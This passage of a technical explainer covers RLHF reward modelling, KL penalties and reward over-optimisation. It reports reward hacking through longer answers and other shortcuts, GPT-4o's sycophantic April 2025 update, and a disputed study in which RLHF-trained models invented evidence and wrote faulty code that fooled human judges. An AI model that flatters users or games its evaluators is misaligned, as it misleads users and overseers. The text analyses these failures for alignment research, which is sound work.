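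Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, had the best average in the 2025 paper, at 84.1%. It scored 98% at spotting off-topic answers and 97% on safety, but 78% on mathematics and 66% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model prompted to judge answers, averaged 79.5% but scored 90% on mathematics.

The sixth category uses questions with several correct answers to test the size of the gaps between scores. For example, "red" and "green" are both correct answers to a question asking for a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the margin between right and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the right ones.

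These figures are not comparable with the 68.9% on summaries, because most of the rejected answers contain a checkable fault and careful judges would seldom disagree about them. Scores on human preferences remain lower. *R-Align* (2026) found that the accuracy of reward models that write out their reasoning before judging levelled off at 73% to 76% on the HelpSteer3 preference data.

### Where the Bradley-Terry assumptions fail

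Some of the remaining error comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that all judges share one scale of quality. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a common fix that gives each judge a reliability $\beta$ and replaces $\sigma(\Delta)$ with $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. At a score gap of 1, a careful judge with $\beta = 2$ picks the better answer 88% of the time, while a careless one with $\beta = 0.5$ picks it only 62% of the time.

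This accounts for carelessness but not for differences in taste. Suppose half the labellers prefer brief answers nine times out of ten, and the other half prefer detailed answers just as strongly. Their votes split evenly, so the fitted reward gap between brief and detailed answers is zero, as if nobody cared about length. Personalised reward models avoid this by also taking information about the judge as input, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models follow individual preferences. A developer who wants one policy for everyone still has to decide whose preferences it should serve.

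Differences in taste can also produce preferences that no set of scores can represent. Three judges might rank three answers as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, but two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Scores cannot form a cycle, so the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. The model is restrictive even without a cycle. If people prefer A to B and B to C by odds of 3 to 1 each, it requires odds of 9 to 1 for A over C.

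Under the Bradley-Terry model, the noise in people's choices depends only on the score gap. In practice, some comparisons are harder to judge than others with the same difference in quality, such as two long proofs where one contains a subtle mistake. If judgments of proofs are twice as noisy as judgments of jokes, a true gap of 2 between two proofs will appear in the fitted scores as a gap of 1. The policy then gets a weaker incentive to improve its proofs than to improve its jokes by the same amount.

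The data are also very sparse. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton contrast reward modelling with public leaderboards that rank chatbots using the Bradley-Terry model. One leaderboard had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, an average of more than 26,000 per chatbot. A reward model's training data typically contain each answer only once. Estimating $N$ separate scores takes on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. A dataset of 64,000 pairs can contain 128,000 different answers, which would require about 1.5 million comparisons.

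Reward models get around this because one network scores every answer from its features, so comparing two answers also provides information about similar ones. Sun, Shen and Ton prove that the fitted score gaps approach the true ones as data accumulate, if the true reward varies smoothly with those features. But the proof offers little practical reassurance because its error bound can shrink very slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound shrinks as $n^{-k/(k+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ is the number of features and $k$ reflects how well behaved the true reward is. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $k = 4$, a thousand times more data would reduce the bound by less than 1%. Reward models do much better in practice, presumably because quality depends on far fewer than 4,096 independent features.

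### Getting only the order right

Sun, Shen and Ton also argue that a reward model does not need accurate probabilities. It only has to put answers in the right order, a property they call order consistency. The Bradley-Terry loss is one way to achieve this, and an ordinary classifier is another. The classifier sees each answer separately, with the label "won" or "lost", and learns to predict which it was. Its score before conversion to a probability then serves as the reward:

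$$L = -\log \sigma(s(x, y_c)) - \log\left(1 - \sigma(s(x, y_r))\right)$$

Here $s$ is the classifier's score. Any standard classification method will work with this loss, including decision trees, because the loss does not subtract one score from the other.

The researchers compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using a stronger reward model in place of human labellers. They judged each reward model by best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes $N$ answers (here 500) and the reward model picks one. The classifiers generally did better, and their advantage grew as the labels became noisier, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. If human judges side with the majority about 84% of the time, then about 16% of real labels are wrong in the sense that they disagree with the majority, which would favour the classifier.

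There are two reasons for caution. First, the simulated labellers made errors according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so the experiments do not show how well either method works when that formula is false. Second, order consistency is enough for best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, but not for reinforcement learning, which maximises their average. Suppose three answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 1.1. A policy that always gives the middle answer averages 1, and one that alternates between the worst and the best averages 0.55. If the middle reward changes to 0.1, the order stays the same, but the alternating policy now has the higher average.

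### Preferences without scores

A more radical alternative drops scores and directly models the probability $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ that people prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$, so it can represent preference cycles. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a framework that trains the policy to write answers that people would prefer to those of an opponent, such as the reference model, with the usual KL penalty.

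Maximizing average reward and maximizing win rate can favour different policies, even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Suppose the opponent's answers always score 0. A policy whose answers always score 1 wins 73% of comparisons. Another policy scores 4 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half. Its average reward is higher, at 1.5, but it wins only 63% of comparisons, because a score of 4 wins barely more often than a score of 3 would. Maximizing average reward can therefore favour a policy that is sometimes much better than the opponent over one that is reliably a little better and wins more often.

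Modelling preferences directly takes 28 judgements to compare eight answers with one another, instead of eight scores, and an answer's result depends on which other answers it is compared with. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on stored comparisons without a separate reward model, but it still relies on the assumptions above because its loss is derived from the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues also found that the rewards implied by DPO-trained policies predicted held-out choices less accurately than an ordinary reward model did at all three sizes.

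### Accuracy and results in training

Developers can't choose a reward model for training by its benchmark accuracy alone. Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores predicted the results of best-of-16 sampling well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. They also trained policies with PPO, using 17 reward models and the same starting policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, averaging around 60.

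Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped in PPO. They were built from a different model family than the policy, or trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

Other work has found similarly weak links between reward model benchmark scores and RLHF results. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), higher RewardBench scores among the top models were correlated with worse results after RLHF. In *R-Align*, the correlation between accuracy on HelpSteer3 and RLHF results was only 0.37. A measure that also checks whether the reward model's stated reasons are sound had a correlation of 0.95, but it applies only to reward models that give reasons. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion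 parameters and found that the largest produced the best policies, but that RewardBench scores did not reliably predict policy quality. Training with the smallest mainly made answers longer.

A reward model's accuracy on benchmarks may not predict how well it works in training. One explanation is that benchmarks use answers from many different models, while in training the reward model scores only answers from the current policy. Another is that accuracy measures only whether the preferred answer gets the higher score, and ignores how far apart the two scores are.

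### Why the spread of rewards matters

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops the second explanation into a theory. Its central quantity is reward variance, which measures how widely the scores vary across the policy's own answers to one prompt. This variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled answers.

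A case with two possible answers shows why this matters. Let the policy give answer A with probability $p$ and answer B otherwise. The average reward is $p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B$, and its slope with respect to the log-odds of A is

$$p(1-p)(r_A - r_B)$$

With $p = 0.5$, the slope is 0.3 for rewards of 1.3 and 0.1, but only 0.005 for rewards of 0.71 and 0.69. Both reward models rank the answers correctly, but the second gives the policy almost no gradient. The reward variance is $p(1-p)(r_A - r_B)^2$, so for a given $p$ the slope is proportional to the square root of the variance.

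Razin and colleagues prove a general version for language models. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power $-1/3$, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. The limit applies to improvements in true quality as well as in the reward model's score. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow. A reward model can also suit one policy and not another, because the variance depends on which answers the policy is likely to give. The proofs of these last two results use a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer.

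The researchers put every reward model on the same overall scale before comparing them, because multiplying all the rewards by ten would otherwise raise the variance. The remaining differences in variance depend largely on how much of a reward model's spread separates answers to the same prompt and how much is only an offset between prompts.

The experiments used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, in place of human judgement. The team trained five reward models on different mixtures of data, ranging from only comparisons of the policy's own answers to only comparisons of other models' answers. They made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. They then used each of the six to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, a form of REINFORCE.

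| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of data from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version of ArmoRM raised true quality, measured by ArmoRM's original score, much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect models even raised that score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, gains from the imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse, as the next section discusses.

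After one training pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The negative correlation should not be taken as a general rule, because the comparison included a reward model designed to be accurate but to move the policy slowly. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. This fits the theory that variance determines how fast the policy moves and accuracy determines whether it moves in the right direction. A second experiment, with four public reward models, showed the danger of relying on variance alone. The model that was least accurate on RewardBench had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in true quality.

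The theory also explains why benchmarks predict best-of-N results much better than PPO results. Best-of-N depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it, even if its scores are close together.

### Later tests

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to use this result in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*. For each group of eight answers, their method spreads the rewards as widely as possible within fixed limits, without changing their average or reversing their order. If four equally likely answers score 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the new rewards are 1, 0.6, 0 and 0. With two public reward models and small Pythia policies, the new rewards raised true quality (again according to ArmoRM) faster than the original rewards did.

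It is less clear that variance caused the gain. The team trained with GRPO, which divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation and so cancels any change of scale. The gain must have come from the new spacing between rewards, which in the example sets the best answers further apart and treats the two worst as equal.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026), by four of the original researchers, shows that the size of the spread is not all that matters and that some mistakes by a reward model speed up training. In the paper's simplified setting, an answer's log-odds grow at a rate set by its probability times its advantage. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the initial rates are $0.01 \times 1.44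 \approx 0.014$ for the best answer and $0.30 \times 1.24 = 0.372$ for the mediocre one. The policy shifts quickly towards the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would lead the policy to the best answer sooner.

Reward model errors usually do little harm on answers that the policy almost never gives or that score below its average reward. Shang and colleagues therefore adjusted the accuracy measure so that a misranked pair does not count as an error if the rejected answer scores below that average. In tests with 13 reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, the adjusted measure usually predicted gains in true quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

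Reward models that do equally well on such measures can still produce different results in training. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), a standard Bradley-Terry reward model and two alternatives performed about equally well in best-of-N sampling, but the policies trained with the two alternatives using PPO quickly deteriorated. For now, the only dependable way to find out how well a reward model works in training is to train a policy with it and have people, or a separate judge, assess its answers.

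## The KL penalty and over-optimisation of the reward model

If a policy trains for long enough against an imperfect reward model, its scores can keep rising while its answers get worse. The classic pipeline's main protection is the KL penalty. For a prompt $x$ and a sampled answer $y$, the second stage maximises the average of

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

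where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and Huang and colleagues use 0.05. If an answer scores 4.5 and the log-ratio is 20, the penalty is $0.05 \times 20 = 1$ and the penalised reward is 3.5.

A log-ratio of 20 means that the policy is about 485 million times as likely as the reference model to give this exact answer. If the answer is 50 tokens long, the log-ratio averages only 0.4 per token, so each token is on average about 1.5 times as likely as under the reference model.

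A single answer can also have a negative log-ratio, if the policy gives it less often than the reference model does, and the formula then adds to the reward. The average over the policy's own answers is never negative. This average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives the penalty its name:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

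It is zero only when the two models give every answer the same probability.

### The policy that the objective favours

The best possible policy for this objective has a simple formula. For one prompt, let

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log Z + \beta \log [\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$. Substituting this for the score turns the average penalised reward of any policy $\pi$ into

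$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second term reaches its best value, zero, only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The reference model gives A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta = 0.5$. The weights are $0.2 \times e^2 = 1.478$ and $0.8 \times e^0 = 0.8$, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.65 and 0.35. This policy has an average penalised reward of 0.41. A policy that always gave A would get a reward of 1 but incur a penalty of $0.5 \times \log 5 = 0.80$, for a penalised reward of about 0.20, roughly the same as the reference model's. With $\beta = 5$ the optimal probability of A is only 0.23, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it is above 0.999.

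In this formula, doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing the spread of the scores. At $\beta = 0.05$, a score advantage of one point multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{20}$, the same factor of 485 million. With enough training, the policy can still move very far from the reference model under a penalty of that size.

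Developers can't calculate $\pi^*$ directly for a real prompt, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer. Reinforcement learning instead moves the policy toward $\pi^*$ in small steps, using sampled answers. DPO uses the formula for $\pi^*$ to train on stored comparisons.

### Charging the penalty

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of their log-ratios. The training program can subtract the whole penalty from the final score or subtract each token's part of it at that token. The example below uses the earlier answer, with a score of 4.5 and a log-ratio of 20, shortened to four tokens.

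| Token | Log-ratio | Reward, charged per token | Reward, charged per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Second | −1 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Third | 10 | −0.50 | 0 |
| End of text | 3 | 4.35 | 3.50 |
| Total | 20 | 3.50 | 3.50 |

Huang and colleagues apply the KL penalty to each token. The choice of a token can't change the penalties on earlier tokens, so the algorithm can leave those out when it assesses that token. A single penalty on the whole answer gives the same gradient on average, but a noisier one, because every token is assessed using the full penalty. Both methods need reproducible log-probabilities, so Huang and colleagues turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

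Developers also have to decide whether the penalty belongs in the reward or in the loss. In the reward, the program treats it as a fixed number, like the score, and uses it to weight the gradient of the answer's log-probability. In the loss, the program differentiates the penalty itself. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the plain log-ratio works in the reward but not in the loss, where its average gradient is zero:

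$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\nabla \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = \sum_y \pi(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The reference model drops out of the gradient because its weights are frozen, and the last sum is zero because probabilities always add up to 1. This kind of penalty therefore adds noise to training without moving the policy back toward the reference model.

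In the two-answer case, at the ideal policy, slightly increasing the log-odds of A raises its log-probability at a rate of 0.35 and lowers that of B at a rate of 0.65. Weighted by the answers' probabilities, 0.65 and 0.35, these changes average to zero. With the penalty in the reward, each change is also multiplied by its answer's log-ratio, 1.18 for A and −0.82 for B, and the average becomes 0.455. Multiplying by $\beta = 0.5$ gives a pull of 0.23 towards the reference model. The reward gives an equal pull in the other direction, $0.65 \times 0.35 \times 1 = 0.23$, so the policy does not change.

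*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also derives the zero average and shows that the version with the penalty in the reward matches the objective that PPO and GRPO normally optimise when the answers come from the current policy. Putting the penalty in the loss requires a different estimate of the KL divergence.

### Over-optimisation with a simulated judge

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes. Measuring the harm those mistakes do would require human judgements at many points in many training runs, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They fitted smaller "proxy" reward models, with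 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised policies, most with 1.2 billion parameters, against the proxies using best-of-N sampling and PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ for fitted constants, the gold scores followed

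$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants differ between the two methods. The first term describes the early gains and the second describes the damage. For reinforcement learning, the peak, where the slope is zero, is at $\log d = a/b - 1$. With invented constants of $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$, the gold score is 0.76 at a KL divergence of 5, peaks at 0.90 at 20, falls to 0.39 at 100 and returns to its starting level at 148. Under this formula, the gain always disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

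The curves fit the data well but have no derivation behind them. The best-of-N curve has more support, because Gao and colleagues chose it using up to 1,000 answers per prompt and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100, the proxy's top answer was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, its top answer was about a pothole that lets water through, and the gold model scored this 0.55, higher than the sponge. Gao and colleagues point out that single prompts are noisy, but the last result also shows that the gold model makes mistakes too.

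Part of the shortfall comes from selecting on noise. If the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, then choosing answers with high proxy scores also favours answers whose noise happens to be positive. When the noise has half the variance of the true quality, only two thirds of the gain in proxy score is a gain in true quality. But some gain always remains, so this kind of noise cannot explain why the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model would keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

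Larger proxies did better. For PPO, the early gains $a$ hardly depended on the proxy's size, but the damage $b$ shrank steadily as the proxy grew. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a better position, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. Picking the best of 1,000 answers has a divergence of only about 5.9, according to the formula $\log N - (N-1)/N$. Knowing what divergence is safe for one method is therefore little help in judging what is safe for the other.

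These experiments used GPT-3 models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, more data gave higher gold scores. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but making four passes through the same comparisons did not improve it at all.

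Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a formula. In their simplified model, each possible answer has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Two separate limits produce this bound. A small KL budget restricts how selective the policy can be, and $M$ comparisons provide information about at most $2M$ answers. Once $K$ passes the logarithm of the data, moving further from the reference model cannot raise the ceiling.

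Because logarithms grow slowly, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 with $p = 1$ raises the data limit by only about 10% and adds about 2.3 to the useful KL budget.

The team tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Without label noise, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. A curve based on $\log M$ fit nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, so the slow growth is more certain than the curve's exact shape.

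The experiments used best-of-N sampling, or drew 8,192 answers per prompt from the reference model and reweighted them with the formula for the ideal policy. Neither method trains a policy, and PPO uses KL divergence much less efficiently than they do, so the bound is better used as a guide to what extra data can achieve than for setting the KL budget of a PPO run.

### A policy that stopped using spaces

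Over-optimisation can also produce text that is obviously bad. Huang and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter policies to summarise Reddit posts with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$. Two runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, summaries from these runs beat human-written ones less than 20% of the time, while those from the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy won nearly 80% of the time.

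The two failed policies ran their words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia", but both had higher penalised rewards than the other runs. At $\beta = 0.05$ their average penalties were about 2.5 and 4.3 points, and the reward model's scores more than offset these. Huang and colleagues note that the optimisation had worked correctly.

The choice of judge may explain part of the low win rate, because the 1-billion-parameter reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs even before PPO. But this disagreement is unlikely to explain the missing spaces. The KL divergence would have been a useful warning of the problem, whereas the penalised reward, which training was maximising, showed no sign of it.

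### Longer answers

Most over-optimisation is less obvious, and the best-documented form is increased length. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 answers from an SFT model with an ordinary reward model and found that longer answers tended to score higher. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that policies in three settings raised their rewards mostly by writing more. A reward based on length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over SFT. They traced the problem mainly to the reward models, which easily pick up length biases from preference data.

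The last result suggests that a higher win rate may not mean better answers. Human and machine judges both tend to favour longer answers, as *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) points out, so a reward model that favours length is partly predicting their preferences correctly. Some benchmarks now estimate the effect of length on the judge's preferences and remove it, although it is unclear whether policies can exploit the corrected score too.

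A small KL penalty does little to stop answers from getting longer, because the policy can lengthen them a lot with little KL divergence. Suppose the reference model ends its answer with a probability of 1% at each token, for an average length of 100 tokens. If the policy lowers this probability to a third of 1%, the average rises to 300 tokens, but the KL divergence over the whole answer is only about 0.9. At $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty for tripling the length is less than 0.05 points of reward. Real answers don't end at random, but the example shows how a tiny change at each token can make the whole answer much longer.

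Correcting for length reduces length bias but may not fix other forms of over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a length correction did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) had more success correcting the reward model itself, which raised length-controlled win rates and in most cases shortened the answers. Reward models also learn other shortcuts. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

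### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Flattery is another shortcut to approval. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

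According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

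Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company released the update and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak check because it relied on much the same kind of approval that the new reward signal had encouraged the model to seek.

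This case is an imperfect example of over-optimising a Bradley-Terry reward model. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users differ from paired comparisons by trained labellers. OpenAI also called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the new signal from that of the other changes. The case still shows that how rewards are combined can matter as much as how accurate each one is.

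### Misleading human judges

The GPT-4o users were judging what they liked. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported a more worrying effect, that RLHF makes models better at convincing careful people of things that are false.

They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on two tasks. One was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice. For this task they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of such arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. The other task was programming, where they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, to imitate people who check programs with a few simple cases. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each argument, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

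| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers judged correct, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers hardly changed. After RLHF, the models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote.

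Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of standard practice. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) examines the code and disputes this. On the question task, the reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward a plausible argument but could not check it. The policy received only the beginning of each passage, and GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of these shortened passages as insufficient to answer the question. In the reproduction, the policy ended up choosing the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

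Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, gave both models the full passage, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept Llama 3.1, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, but the change of model or prompting also made a difference.

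The reproduction covers only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The programming task had milder versions of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short, and nobody has rerun it with the fault fixed. Wen's team defended the limited information as a deliberate imitation of judges who can't check everything, but their paper does not mention it.

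The human results still hold for those particular models, which did fool people more often. They are good evidence that a policy learns to persuade when neither it nor its reward model can identify the right answer, but they do little to show that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the right answer can be found.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training early, which worked as well as a KL penalty in experiments by Gao and colleagues. Runs with different penalties reached the same gold score at the same KL divergence, and a stronger penalty only made the policy converge sooner. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, so it doesn't show that the penalty is useless in general.

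Early stopping requires finding the point where answer quality peaks, and the proxy score can't be used for this because it keeps rising past that point. Developers can instead save copies of the policy during training and have people, or a judge that played no part in the reward, compare the copies' answers. Stopping at the peak avoids the decline but cannot raise the peak, which depends on the reward model.

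A second remedy is to train several reward models and lower an answer's reward when they disagree. Suppose four of them score an answer 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and 0.3. The average is 1.5. A worst-case rule uses the lowest score, 0.3, while a milder rule subtracts the variance from the average, which gives about 1.0. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tried both rules with four reward models that differed only in their random seed. Under the milder rule, answers grew almost to the maximum length, as they did under plain PPO. The worst-case rule kept them shorter, and so did a strict KL penalty with a single reward model.

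Shorter answers are not necessarily better, but it is easy to see why the milder rule failed. Reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to share the same biases, and if all four favour long answers, there is no disagreement to detect. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly concluded in a 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Newer work tries to build reward models that are harder to exploit. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, keep the Bradley-Terry model but build each reward from a small number of non-negative factors to suppress shortcuts such as length and style. They report substantially less over-optimisation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* gives the reward model information from inside the policy as it trains. The idea came from seeing that the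 policy's hidden states looked clearly different for answers that exploited the reward model than for normal ones. The published illustration covers only 16 answers, so this difference is worth investigating further but is not yet a reliable way to detect exploitation.

The remaining option is to collect fresh labels on the current policy's answers and refit the reward model. This addresses the cause that Gao and colleagues consider most important, since it brings the unfamiliar answers into the training data. They extended their curve to $k$ rounds of refitting, each covering an equal share of the total distance $d$:

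$$R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k)$$

With the invented constants from before and a KL divergence of 100, one round gives a gold score of 0.39 and four rounds give 3.17. This improvement is unrealistically large. The formula assumes $a$ and $b$ stay the same, so every round improves the policy as much as the first, although a policy that has already improved probably has less left to gain. It also assumes the distances covered in each round add up. Gao and colleagues presented the formula as an extrapolation and did not test it.

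The case for refitting therefore rests more on the reasoning and on older results, such as the Pong experiments of Christiano and colleagues, than on the formula. Refitting also doesn't correct for the limits of the people who supply the labels. If they prefer flattery, or have only three minutes to check a long argument, the new reward model will learn the same preferences from their new comparisons.

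## REINFORCE and its baselines

The reinforcement learning stage uses an answer's penalised reward to update the policy's weights. Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the result. This requires every step from the weights to the result to be smooth, but RLHF includes a step that isn't smooth: picking each token at random from the policy's probabilities.

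Suppose the policy is summarising the post about the first date and gives "beach" a probability of 0.60 and "lake" 0.40 as the next word. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "beach" if the number is below 0.60. If it draws 0.35, a small change in the weights that raises the probability to 0.601 changes neither the text nor the reward model's score. If it draws 0.6005, the same change switches the word from "lake" to "beach" and the score jumps. The slope of the score with respect to the weights is therefore zero except at the jumps, so backpropagation can't use it.

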